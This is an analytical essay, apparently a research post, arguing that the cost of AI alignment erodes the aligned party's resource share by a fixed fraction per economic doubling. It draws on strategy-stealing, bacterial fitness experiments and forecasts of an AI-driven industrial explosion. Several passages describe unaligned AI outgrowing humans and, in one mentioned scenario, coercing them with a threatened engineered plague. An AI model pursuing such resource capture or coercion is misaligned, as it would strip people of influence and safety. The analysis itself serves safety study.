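# Measuring the loss of resource share in economic doublings rather than calendar years

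## Resource shares, growth rates and the cost of alignment

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Most writing on it concerns how to train such systems, but some concerns what happens once they share an economy with systems that pursue other goals. If alignment costs something, the people who pay for it may grow their wealth a little more slowly than rivals who do not. Over a long enough period, even a slight gap in growth could leave them with a small share of the world's resources, without anyone attacking them.

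The problem can be stated with two parties. The *aligned party* consists of people and the AI systems acting for them, whose share of resources is at stake. The *unaligned party* consists of AI systems, or their backers, that pursue other goals and do not bear the cost of alignment. *Resources* are anything either party can use to get more later, such as money, factories, computers, energy and land.

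### The case for expecting shares to hold

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gave a reason to think that resource shares might stay roughly constant. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. Humans could copy whatever the AI does to build up its influence, using 99 times the resources. So humans should end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future, on average across possible outcomes.

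The argument depends on the premise "could do as well", which Christiano calls the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Under this assumption, whatever plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching plan that wins them about as much flexible influence. Humans need flexible influence because they do not yet know what they want in the long run and must be able to put it to any use later. The assumption easily holds for making money, because an aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account.

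The phrase "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some board games an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy, and both would win, which is impossible. So the second player has no winning strategy. In the comments under the post, Christiano explained that an aligned AI uses whatever planning procedure its rival would have used to find its moves, so it too need not watch the rival and imitate each move.

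The arithmetic behind the 99% comes from the researcher Jessica Taylor, who proved it for an idealised contest in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, every player picks an action, and the players then divide a prize of total size 1. The division can also depend on a fact that nobody knows in advance. The game is symmetric if winnings depend only on which actions are taken and not on who takes them. Taylor showed that in a symmetric unit-sum game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, whatever the unknown fact is. Christiano's 99% is the case k = 100.

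In the proof, 99 of 100 players belong to the aligned party and the other is the unaligned AI. Each of the 99 independently picks its action by the same method as the AI, with the same odds if the AI chooses at random. By symmetry, all 100 players then have equal expected winnings. Since the winnings add up to 1, the AI expects 1% and the aligned party 99%. With larger numbers, the majority splits into groups the size of the minority, and each group copies the minority's method.

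The result guarantees a minimum share, which rises in steps because k has to be a whole number. A coalition with 60% of the players can count on only half the prize, and a commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition just short of two-thirds can do no better than half. Taylor noted that a small coalition probably finds it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse, but that the majority's method still works because it requires coordination only inside groups as small as the minority. Copying is a harder problem. In the real world the best way to gain resources depends on one's circumstances, so "the same action" has to mean something like the same way of turning circumstances into a plan. Taylor thought it far from obvious how to infer this from another agent's behaviour.

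Christiano concedes that there is no clean argument for the strategy-stealing assumption and treats it as a plausible default. Much of the post describes eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is a failure of alignment. If people can build smart AI but not aligned AI, "build a very smart AI" is a strategy that only the unaligned party can use.

### What a slower growth rate does to the argument

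Suppose that alignment works and the aligned party can follow every strategy that the unaligned party follows, but earns a little less from each. Taylor's symmetry condition then fails, because the same action yields different winnings for the two parties.

A made-up case shows how much this matters. The unaligned party starts with 1 unit of resources and doubles it every 9 years. The aligned party starts with 99 units, divided equally among 99 groups. Each group invests exactly as the unaligned party does, and nobody takes anything from it, but it needs 10 years to double. After 90 years the unaligned party has doubled ten times and holds 1,024 units. Each aligned group has doubled nine times and holds 512, half as much as the unaligned party.

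A *doubling* is one twofold increase in a party's resources, and the *doubling time* is the calendar time it takes, which in this example is 9 years for one party and 10 for the other. The *growth factor*, G, is a party's final resources divided by its starting resources. Unless stated otherwise, G refers to the unaligned party, so here G is 1,024. A growth factor of G corresponds to log2(G) doublings, so the unaligned party's resources double 10 times.

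The *growth rate* is the proportional speed at which resources increase at any moment. With steady growth it equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the doubling time, or about 7.7% a year for the unaligned party and 6.9% for the aligned party. The *growth penalty*, written τ (tau), is the fraction by which the aligned party's growth rate falls short of the unaligned party's, so here τ is 10%. Compounded once a year, the same growth would be 8.0% and 7.2%. The shortfall between those rates, before rounding, is not exactly 10%, so the moment-by-moment rate is better to work with.

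There are also two ways to measure the aligned party's share of resources. The *relative share* is the aligned party's resources divided by the unaligned party's, so it can exceed 1. In the example, it starts at 99 and falls to 49.5 (50,688 divided by 1,024) after 90 years. The *share of the total* is the aligned party's resources divided by everyone's, so it lies between 0 and 100%. It falls from 99% to 98% over the same period.

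These figures describe the same event but leave very different impressions, because the relative share has halved while the share of the total has fallen by only one percentage point. If the two parties had started level, the same 90 years would have reduced the relative share from 1 to 0.5 and the share of the total from 50% to 33%. The share of the total equals the relative share divided by one plus the relative share. Relative share is easier to calculate with, because a given growth penalty cuts it by the same proportion wherever the parties start (it follows a power law in G). Share of the total is usually what people care about in the end, so it helps to know which measure a writer is using before judging how serious a loss is.

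For many purposes, an aligned party that has grown 512 times richer need not mind that its rival has grown 1,024 times richer. Christiano minds because he thinks present decisions, short of causing extinction, mostly affect the far future by changing the relative weight of different preferences. On that view, the ratio between the two parties' wealth matters much more than how rich the aligned party is. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* discusses a related mechanism among states, in which a single country might come to out-produce all the others combined simply by growing faster for long enough.

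### Where a growth penalty could come from

The cost of alignment is usually called the *alignment tax*. LessWrong's reference entry *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra cost of making sure that an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. This includes longer development, extra computing power and worse performance as well as money. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If aligning a system destroys all of its usefulness, the choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. The entry puts the likely tax somewhere between these extremes. The EA Forum's entry credits Christiano with distinguishing two responses: getting the tax paid, through persuasion or coordination among developers, and reducing it through better algorithms.

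An alignment tax does not always reduce a company's growth rate. A company that spends one extra year testing its systems, once, may then grow as fast as everyone else. But suppose a company must permanently assign a tenth of its machines to checking the work of the others. If machines build more machines, only nine-tenths of its stock is building, so it grows at 90% of the rate it otherwise could.

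A one-time loss of resources reduces the aligned party's relative share once, while slower growth keeps reducing it. If the aligned party in the example lost 10% of its resources at the start and then grew at the full rate, its relative share would drop from 99 to 89.1 and stay there, leaving it with 98.9% of the total. A 10% growth penalty would take about one and a half doublings of the unaligned party's resources, or 14 years in the example, to reduce the relative share by as much. The share would fall by half after ten doublings and by three-quarters after twenty.

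Attempts to measure the tax do not yet settle which kind it is. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, observed that the concept was widely discussed but had no formal definition, and proposed a geometric one. A model represents information as directions in a space of many dimensions, and Young's tax rate is the degree to which the direction for safety overlaps with the directions that carry the model's capabilities. Where they do not overlap, developers can improve safety without losing capability. This definition describes a trade-off inside one model, and deriving a growth penalty from it would also require an account of how a model's capabilities affect its owner's growth and whether the loss recurs as the owner builds more.

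Saving raises the same issue, even without any AI engineering. People want to spend some of their wealth on living well now, while an AI with purely long-term goals could reinvest everything. Christiano treats this as a one-time disadvantage, in which people who care less about the distant future have less influence from the outset and the contest then proceeds as before. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, doubted that the disadvantage occurs only once and added that even a single loss could forfeit much of the future's potential value. Whether the disadvantage recurs depends largely on how people fund their consumption. If they set aside a tenth of their wealth at the start, live on that, and invest the rest, Christiano's description fits. If they instead consume a tenth of their investment earnings each year, they grow at 90% of the AI's rate indefinitely, a growth penalty of 10%.

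### The simple model and its assumptions

Two assumptions hold from here on unless explicitly dropped. First, shares change only through growth, so neither party seizes, sabotages or destroys what the other has. Second, the penalty reduces the growth rate by a constant fraction τ, rather than reducing the level of output once.

The first assumption is a large one. Critics in the comments on Christiano's post think that force or secrecy would decide the outcome before differences in growth could, since a hidden group with a tiny fraction of the world's resources might win with a single surprise attack, which the victim could not copy afterwards. Lukas Finnveden added there that Taylor's proof requires a prize of fixed size, so it does not cover a party that can credibly threaten to destroy value, for instance by causing extinction. Christiano includes a version of this among the eleven failures,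 in which an AI that cares only about paperclips gains leverage by threatening to release an engineered plague that would harm humans but not the AI. These critics may well be right. The simple model describes cases where property is secure enough, or defence strong enough, for a slow difference in growth to have time to matter.

In those cases one must also choose whether to measure the loss per year or per doubling. The aligned party in the example lost half of its relative share over 90 years, which is about 0.8% a year, or about 7% with each doubling of the unaligned party's resources. The two rates are equivalent as long as the unaligned party takes 9 years to double. But suppose that AI and robots speed up both parties alike, so that the doubling time falls to 9 months for the unaligned party and 10 months for the aligned party. At 0.8% a year, the aligned party's relative share would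 still take 90 years to halve. At 7% per doubling, it would take seven and a half years.

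## How a growth penalty reduces relative share with each doubling

If the growth penalty is a fixed fraction of the growth rate, the loss of relative share per doubling is fixed, however fast the doublings come.

### The derivation

U denotes the unaligned party's resources and A the aligned party's. The unaligned party grows at a rate g(t), which may change over time, and the aligned party grows at (1 − τ)g(t).

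Logarithms simplify the comparison because they turn multiplication into addition. When a quantity grows at rate g, its natural logarithm (ln) rises by g per unit of time, so ln U rises at rate g(t) and ln A rises at rate (1 − τ)g(t).

The relative share, R, is A divided by U, so ln R = ln A − ln U. Therefore ln R changes at the rate (1 − τ)g(t) − g(t) = −τg(t).

Now add up these changes over the whole period. The sum of all the g(t) is the total rise in ln U, and that is ln G, since G is the unaligned party's growth factor. So ln R falls by τ × ln G, and undoing the logarithm gives

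R(end) = R(start) × G^(−τ)

In terms of the number of doublings, n = log2(G), this is

R(end) = R(start) × 2^(−τn)

Dates and durations entered the calculation only through g(t) and dropped out in the sum. In the earlier example, 1,024^(−0.1) is exactly one half, which matches the fall from 99 to 49.5.

Each time the unaligned party's resources double, the aligned party's grow by a factor of 2^0.9, or 1.866. The ratio of aligned to unaligned resources therefore falls to 1.866/2 = 93.3% of its previous value, however long the doubling takes.

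With a 10% growth penalty, the relative share halves over ten doublings of the unaligned party's resources, however long those doublings take. Three made-up histories illustrate this. The first is the earlier example, with a doubling every 9 years. In the second, growth accelerates. The first doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so all ten fit into just under 40 years and the last takes two weeks. In the third, growth slows. The first doubling takes one year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, so the tenth ends after 1,023 years. The timing does affect when people would notice the loss. In the accelerating history, the relative share takes 39 years to fall to 71% of its starting value, and then only 15 months to fall to 50%.

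The derivation assumes that the same g(t) drives both parties and that the penalty is proportional to the growth rate. The first assumption fails if a party's growth rate depends on its own size, as in the scenario Forethought considered, where the biggest country grows fastest. The second fails if alignment takes a fixed amount, c, off the growth rate. In that case, ln R would fall by c every year, so the loss would depend on the number of years.

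If g(t) turns negative, the formula implies that the aligned party shrinks more slowly than its rival and regains some of its relative share. That is hard to believe of a company that must use a tenth of its machines for checking, since it would have to do so in a slump too. The formula is best used only for periods in which resources grow.

If the penalty τ changes over time, the formula should use its average over doublings. Suppose the penalty is 20% during one slow doubling that takes 50 years, and 5% during nine fast doublings that take five years altogether. The average penalty is nearly 19% over calendar time but 6.5% over doublings. With 6.5% in the formula, the relative share falls to 64% of its starting value. A calendar average gives too much weight to the penalty during long, slow periods and too little to the penalty during short booms.

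### The halving rule

The aligned party's relative share halves after exactly 1/τ doublings of the unaligned party's resources, where τ is the growth penalty. That takes 100 doublings with a 1% penalty, 20 with a 5% penalty, and 10 with a 10% penalty. At 5%, for example, the aligned party completes 19 doublings while its rival completes 20, so it has half as much as it would have had without the penalty.

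Because doublings compound, the gaps between these cases are much larger than they look. The unaligned party grows about a thousandfold in 10 doublings, about a millionfold in 20, and by a factor of about 10^30 in 100. Cutting the penalty from 10% to 5% therefore lets it grow a further thousandfold before the aligned party's relative share halves.

### Relative share and share of the total

The halving rule applies only to the relative share, R. The change in the share of the total, R/(1 + R), depends heavily on the starting value of R. The table below uses a 10% penalty.

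| Doublings of the unaligned party | Relative share, starting at 99 | Share of the total | Relative share, starting at 1 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99.0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 49.5 | 98.0% | 0.5 | 33.3% |
| 20 | 24.8 | 96.1% | 0.25 | 20.0% |
| 40 | 6.2 | 86.1% | 0.063 | 5.9% |
| 66.3 | 1 | 50.0% | 0.010 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.097 | 8.8% | 0.001 | 0.1% |

An aligned party that starts with 99% of all resources loses only about three percentage points over its rival's first 20 doublings, in which the rival grows about a millionfold. Their shares are equal after n doublings when 2^(−0.1n) = 1/99, which gives n = log2(99)/0.1, or about 66. An aligned party that starts level with its rival loses share noticeably from the first doubling.

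The two cases are parts of a single curve. After 66 doublings, the party that began with 99% has fallen to 50%, where the evenly matched party began, and from then on it loses share just as fast. The curve is S-shaped, steepest at 50% and flat near 100% and zero. A 10% penalty reduces share by about 1.7 percentage points per doubling near 50% and by about 0.07 near 99%.

Each doubling of the starting ratio therefore delays parity by 1/τ economic doublings. At a 10% penalty, a starting ratio ten times higher delays parity by about 33 doublings. At a 1% penalty, an aligned party that starts with 99% would reach parity only after about 663 doublings, and growth may well hit physical limits long before that.

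### Whose doublings to count

The n in the formula counts the unaligned party's doublings. Economic forecasts more often describe the whole economy, which grows at a rate between those of the two parties. Using the whole economy's doublings as n therefore understates the loss.

Suppose the parties start at 99 to 1, the penalty is 10% and the whole economy doubles 20 times. For most of that period nearly everything belongs to the aligned party, so the economy grows at close to the aligned party's slower rate, while the unaligned party runs ahead. To find its number of doublings, n, one solves

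99 × 2^(0.9n) + 2^n = 100 × 2^20

The solution is about 22.2, so the relative share falls from 99 to 21.3 and the aligned party ends with 95.5% of the total. Using 20 in the formula instead gives a relative share of 24.8 and 96.1% of the total, which is close enough for most purposes.

Mistaking the whole economy's doublings for the unaligned party's matters much more at larger penalties. At a penalty of 50%, with the same start and the same 20 doublings of the whole economy, the unaligned party doubles about 26.6 times and the aligned party finishes with about 1% of the total. Assuming that the unaligned party doubles only 20 times would give nearly 9%.

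The unaligned party's share cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far its doublings can outnumber the economy's. If it starts with 1%, its share can grow at most 100-fold, so its resources can double at most about 6.6 more times than the economy. Once it owns nearly everything, its resources and the economy double at almost the same rate.

One can also count the aligned party's own doublings. At a 10% penalty, it completes 9 doublings while its rival completes 10, so its relative share halves with every 9 of its own doublings. In general, the number of its own doublings per halving is (1 − τ)/τ. For small penalties this is close to 1/τ, the number of rival doublings, but at 50% the aligned party's relative share halves with every doubling of its own resources, or every two of its rival's.

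### A test: two countries that save differently

In 2026, Damon Binder estimated how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work, and gave an example that can serve as a check. Two countries start at the same size, and each could grow at 0.80 a year. One saves everything it produces and the other saves half. Binder wrote that after two years the first will have twice the production of the second.

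A country that saves half of its output grows at half the rate it could, so τ is 50%. Over two years, the logarithm of the thriftier country's output rises by 0.80 × 2 = 1.6, so its output grows by a factor of e^1.6, or 4.95, which is about 2.3 doublings. By the formula, the other country's relative share is then 4.95^(−0.5) = 0.45. The thriftier country produces 2.2 times as much, so Binder's "twice" is rounded down slightly. By the halving rule, the ratio reaches exactly two after two doublings of the thriftier country's output, or about 21 months.

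The 0.80 must be a continuously compounded annual rate, under which output doubles about every ten months. If it were 80% growth compounded once a year, output after two years would have grown by a factor of 3.24 (1.8²) in one country and 1.96 (1.4²) in the other, a ratio of only 1.65.

Suppose both countries grow more slowly, so that the one that saves everything grows at 2% a year. It still pulls ahead by a factor of two once its economy has doubled twice, but that takes 69 years. The penalty and the loss of relative share per doubling are unchanged.

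Binder used the example to question whether people will consume as much as the Ramsey model, a standard economic model, predicts, since countries, firms and individuals who compete for position can within a few years overtake rivals that save less. In the model, a single planner chooses how much an isolated economy should save. If the planner discounts the future only slightly compared with the rate at which the economy could grow, the best savings rate is roughly 1/θ, where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Binder cites estimates of θ between about 1 and 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists whose average answer was 1.35.

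Compared with a rival that reinvests everything, those values imply growth penalties between about zero and 50%, and 26% at the survey's average. Because 1/θ does not depend on the possible growth rate, consumption in this model reduces growth by a fixed proportion, as the formula requires, as long as discounting stays small relative to growth. Binder's country that saves half is at the high end of this range.

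### The same measure in bacteria

Biologists have measured this quantity in the laboratory for decades. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestral strain and let them evolve. Lenski explains in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* that researchers move 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium every day. The bacteria then grow 100-fold before the glucose runs out, which is log2(100), or about 6.6, doublings a day. The populations have passed 75,000 generations.

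Researchers measure how much the bacteria have improved by making them compete with their ancestors, which Lenski's group can revive from frozen samples taken at many points in the experiment. *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli* (Wiser and Lenski, 2015) describes the procedure. Researchers thaw both strains, grow them separately for a day under the experiment's usual conditions so that neither has an advantage, and then put equal volumes of each into one flask. They spread a sample on a plate immediately and another after 24 hours. One strain can digest the sugar arabinose and the other cannot. This makes no difference in the flask, but on the plate one strain forms white colonies and the other forms red ones, so counting colonies shows how many cells of each strain there were at the start and the end.

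The *relative fitness* of strain A compared with strain B is then

w = ln(A's growth factor) / ln(B's growth factor)

Wiser and Lenski point out that this fraction equals the ratio of the two strains' numbers of doublings. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the result, and with base 2 the top and bottom of the fraction are the two counts. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* (2026) writes it that way.

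Here, the slower strain's growth penalty is 1 − 1/w, where w is the faster strain's fitness relative to the slower one. De Visser and Lenski (2002) report that the twelve populations had an average fitness of 1.72 relative to the ancestor after 20,000 generations, so the ancestor's growth penalty is 42%.

At that fitness, one day of competition would start with 2.5 million cells of each strain and end with about 500 million cells in total, Lenski's figure for a fully grown culture. For the population to grow 100-fold while the evolved strain doubles 1.72 times as often as the ancestor, the ancestor must double about 4.35 times and the evolved strain about 7.49 times. That leaves roughly 51 million ancestral cells and 449 million evolved ones, so the ancestor's share falls from half the population to about a tenth.

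The formula gives the same result. The evolved strain grew by a factor of about 180, and 180^(−0.42) is 0.11, the ratio of 51 million to 449 million. It also matters whose doublings one counts, because the culture as a whole doubled 6.6 times, fewer than the evolved strain but more than the ancestor.

This outcome depends little on elapsed time because the glucose sets the total amount of growth. Once the glucose runs out, the shares stop changing, however long the flask stays in the incubator. If a cooler incubator slowed both strains by the same factor and they still used up the glucose, the final ratio would be the same.

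Much of the design serves to meet the conditions for a constant τ. Lenski grows the competitors together, so a badly washed flask or a slightly warm incubator affects both equally, just as two parties can share one g(t). He also chose a medium with a single scarce nutrient and a low density of cells to keep a strain's fitness from depending on how common it is. In richer cultures, one strain can feed on another's waste products, and a strain may then do better when it is rare. Some such effects appeared in the experiment anyway, but they are usually small beside the overall gains in fitness.

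Even so, w is an average over the whole day and mixes two kinds of advantage. Lenski reports that nearly all of the improvement in the first 2,000 generations came from faster growth and a shorter lag, the pause before bacteria in fresh medium start to multiply. A shorter lag gives the strain a head start once a day. If researchers diluted the cultures 10,000-fold instead of 100-fold, there would be twice as many doublings after each pause, and the head start would count for less per doubling. Similarly, if one party in an economy paid a one-time cost and then grew at full speed, its loss would look like a growth penalty when measured over a few doublings, but the apparent penalty would shrink as the measurement covered more doublings.

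Giving each strain a single growth rate also assumes that strains can be ranked. De Visser and Lenski found that they can be in the *E. coli* experiment, where fitness measured between two evolved samples matched what their separate scores predicted. Lenski mentions a 1983 yeast experiment in which strains could not be ranked. An early evolved strain beat the ancestor and a later one beat the early one, but the later one lost to the ancestor. When rivals interfere with each other like this, a party has no single τ, because the value depends on which rival it faces.

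### Per doubling or per hour

Biologists have also argued over whether to report a ratio of growth rates. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, objects that the ratio does not measure how fast evolution happens. The difference between the two strains' growth rates drives the change in their proportions. Biologists call this difference the selection coefficient and measure it per hour or per day.

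In a hypothetical case, one species doubles every hour and another every ten hours, and each has a mutant whose growth rate is 0.007 per hour higher than normal. Both mutants gain on their neighbours by about 0.7% an hour. But the ratio of mutant to normal growth rate is 1.01 in the fast species and 1.10 in the slow one, so a researcher who mistook this ratio for the speed of evolution would expect the slow species to evolve ten times faster. The slow species does change ten times as much per generation, but both change by the same amount per hour.

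Chevin thinks the rate of evolution per generation is what matters most when comparing species, and recommends multiplying the selection coefficient by the generation time. For organisms that reproduce by splitting in two, ignoring deaths, this equals the growth-rate ratio minus 1, multiplied by ln 2 (about 0.693). Leaving out the ln 2 overstates selection per generation by a factor of 1.44.

A growth penalty of 10% reduces relative share by about 7% with each doubling, not 10%. The loss is about 0.1 × 0.693 because a doubling is only 0.693 units of growth on the natural logarithm scale, where one unit is growth by a factor of 2.718.

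Chevin looked at nine articles that had measured fitness in continuously growing organisms. Six gave only the ratio of the mutants' growth rate to the normal strain's, without the normal strain's growth rate, which readers would need to calculate how fast the mutants were spreading per hour. Similarly, τ is enough to calculate the share lost per doubling under a growth penalty, but dating that loss also requires a forecast of g(t).

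## The view that faster growth makes small penalties urgent

At the pace of recent decades, the world economy takes roughly 25 years to double. By the halving rule, a growth penalty of 10% would then take about 250 years to halve the aligned party's relative share. Hardly anyone plans that far ahead, and people would have generations to find a way of aligning AI that slows growth less.

If AI and robots made the economy double every year, the same ten doublings would take ten years, and at one doubling a month they would take ten months. On this view, the aligned party could lose much of its share of resources within a few years because of a penalty that looks negligible today, so people should work on reducing the penalty before growth speeds up.

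| Doubling time of the unaligned party | Relative share lost per year, 10% penalty | Time to halve, 10% penalty | Time to halve, 1% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 0.28% | 250 years | 2,500 years |
| 1 year | 6.7% | 10 years | 100 years |
| 1 month | 56% | 10 months | 8 years |

When the economy doubles faster, people have less time to respond to a penalty. Suppose engineers notice a 10% penalty and need five years of research to eliminate it. If the economy doubles every 25 years, the aligned party loses 1.4% of its relative share in the meantime. If it doubles every year, the party loses 29%. If it doubled every month, the party would keep only a sixty-fourth of its relative share, but sixty doublings would multiply the economy by about 10^18, which is surely impossible on Earth.

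The urgency of the problem therefore depends on how fast an economy could double and whether people could agree to accept slower growth.

### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

The most detailed estimate is in Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026). An *industrial explosion* is a rapid acceleration of physical production once AI and robots can build more factories and robots without human labour. Binder assumes that machines do all the work and that production otherwise works as it does today. Growth then depends on how quickly the existing factories, machines and power plants can produce more of themselves.

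The US government's input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other, such as how many dollars of steel go into a dollar's worth of cars. Binder divided the 2017 tables into 398 sectors. For each sector, he added data on the equipment and buildings it needs per dollar of annual output and how fast they wear out.

The calculation is easiest to follow in an economy with a single good. Each dollar of output uses up m dollars of materials and d dollars of replacements for worn-out equipment, and it takes k dollars of equipment to produce. To grow at rate g, the economy must also add g × k dollars of new equipment a year for each dollar of output. If nobody consumes anything, these uses account for all of the output, so 1 = m + d + gk, which gives

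g = (1 − m − d)/k

With made-up values of 0.5 for m, 0.05 for d and 0.75 for k, g is 0.6 a year and the economy doubles every 14 months.

With 398 sectors, m, d and k become tables M, D and K, output becomes a list y with one number for each sector, and the equation becomes y = My + Dy + gKy. The economy grows steadily only if every sector grows at the same rate, and a theorem about tables of non-negative numbers (the Perron–Frobenius theorem) implies that only one mix of outputs allows this. The value of g for that mix, called the Von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest rate the economy can sustain.

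The fastest-growing mix of output is very different from that of the present US economy. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%.

Binder accounted for the cost of robots and computers by having each sector buy computing in proportion to its wage bill, plus robots for its manual work. He priced a robot body at $30,000. A robot working around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. For computing, he used Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations per second are probably enough to match a human brain. The plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, but at the central value one server costing $425,000, including its share of the building and cooling, replaces more than a hundred workers. Raising both costs tenfold lengthens the doubling time from about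 11 months to a year and a half.

The result also depends on how many hours the machines run. In the "emergency" case, every plant works day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic stops for maintenance and cooling. In the theoretical maximum, every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two. He then added, one at a time, the things that would slow that economy down.

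| Assumptions, each added to those above | Doubling time, emergency use | Doubling time, 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computing replace labour | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy cost more | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction takes time | 14 months (1.2 years) | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months (2.2 years) | 15 months (1.2 years) |

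Binder estimates that scarcer metals would lower a growth rate of 0.79 a year by only about 0.02, because mining is such a small part of the economy. The effect arises because miners need more equipment per tonne as they use up the best deposits, perhaps two to three times as much for copper, nickel, lead and zinc over the first several doublings.

Energy is a bigger problem. Building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy ran entirely on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45, a doubling time of about 18 months. With nuclear power, it would fall to 0.50, a doubling time of about 17 months.

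Construction delays do more harm when growth is faster. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, materials committed to a two-year building project produce nothing while the rest of the economy grows nearly fivefold. Binder's table includes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Because builders commit materials gradually, a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of construction, which is slower than the best current practice, such as the 168 days Tesla took to build its Shanghai factory. Even an average wait of two years for buildings would only lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49, a doubling time of 17 months.

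Consumption has by far the largest effect, and it is the hardest to predict because it depends on what people choose. Suppose the unaligned party reinvests everything and doubles every 1.2 years, while the aligned party consumes as much as Binder's illustration assumes and doubles every 2.2 years. Their growth rates are 0.59 and 0.32, so the growth penalty is 46%, and the aligned party's relative share would halve in about two and a half years. The growth lost to checking AI systems could be small by comparison.

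These are the fastest rates that present production methods allow, not forecasts of what anyone will build. Vasco Grilo objected, when he shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. The table likewise gives the pace of one scenario without its probability, though the argument for urgency can still hold, since a moderate chance of losing a large share in a decade may be reason enough to prepare.

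### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy has too few machine-tool makers and too many shops to grow at these rates right away. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, a planner decides which sectors to expand while keeping people's consumption at its current level. The model has 71 sectors because the full set would make the calculation too slow.

Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the US now makes so little of either compared with what rapid growth needs. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important sectors because they are already large and expanding them takes a lot of capital. Everything uses energy, so Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

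With plants in emergency use and no construction delays, output doubles in 2.4 years. Realistic delays lengthen this to about four years. The next doubling takes roughly half as long, because by then the economy has mostly shifted towards the fastest-growing mix. Tearing down houses and shops to reuse their materials would save a few months at most.

In a simpler model from the same article, investors put a fixed fraction of national output into a fully automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13%, roughly what the US now spends on physical capital, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1%. Because the much smaller investment delays the doubling by only about seven years, a small group of investors could set off the process even if most people didn't want to take part.

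These figures give a rough date for the first halving of relative share, which takes ten doublings at a 10% penalty. The first doubling takes four years and the next takes two. If the remaining eight take 1.2 years each, the total is about 16 years from full automation. If people consume as in Binder's illustration and those eight take 2.2 years each, the total is about 24 years. Both totals are far below 250 years, though they treat energy output as a stand-in for the unaligned party's resources and assume Earth has room for a thousandfold expansion.

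### Doublings faster than once a year

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, described a longer sequence with three stages. They think the first stage, in which AI systems direct human workers, could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots take over the physical work too, and the stock of robots and factories copies itself about once a year. In the third, nanotechnology (machines that build things at the scale of molecules) might produce devices that copy themselves in days or weeks.

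A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, so at a 10% penalty the aligned party would lose about a fifth of its relative share in the first of these stages alone. This stage also looks the most optimistic compared with Binder's results. He found that energy output cannot double in the first two years, even with full automation and full reinvestment, because the industries that make capital goods are too small. Better-directed workers could raise output tenfold in a few years only if they also found much better ways to use existing plant.

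The estimates for the robot stage agree well, though Binder thinks growth would actually be faster. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* keeps to technology that exists or once existed but lets factories choose different methods. Present methods suit an economy in which workers are expensive and machines are cheap to finance. With robots, labour would be cheap and machines expensive to finance, so a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and less machinery per tonne would beat a 2017 mill with five workers and far more equipment. The growth rate that the US tables would allow with free labour has more than halved since 1947 because industry has replaced workers with machines.

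Removing the offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that exist only because people work there brings the growth rate to 0.88 a year, a doubling every nine and a half months. Better management, cheaper machines that wear out sooner and more labour-heavy methods bring it to 1.28. In a separate calculation, Binder used a program to pick the cheapest method for each comparable good from the tables of five different years between 1947 and 2017. With most of the other changes added, the rate reached 1.7 to 1.8. He describes the exercise as a grab bag of effects, each uncertain, and settles on a range of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

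At that speed, construction time starts to limit growth. If capital could grow at rate r without delays but each new machine takes L years to come into service, the actual growth rate g satisfies g = r × e^(−gL). With a delay of half a year and r = 2, growth is 1.13 a year. Doubling r to 4 raises it only to 1.71. Making machines more productive therefore raises growth by less and less unless people also find ways to build faster.

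Binder also looked for a limit that would hold even with better technology, and found one in energy. A solar panel's *energy payback time* is how long it takes to generate the energy used to make it. An economy that runs on solar panels cannot grow faster than one divided by that time. If the payback time is two years, for example, the stock of panels can grow at no more than 0.5 a year, even if all their power goes into making new ones. For present-day solar power, he gets a payback time of about 1.6 years and a limit of 0.64 a year, a doubling every 13 months. This counts the energy used all along the supply chain but not the energy needed to build the supply chain's factories and machinery.

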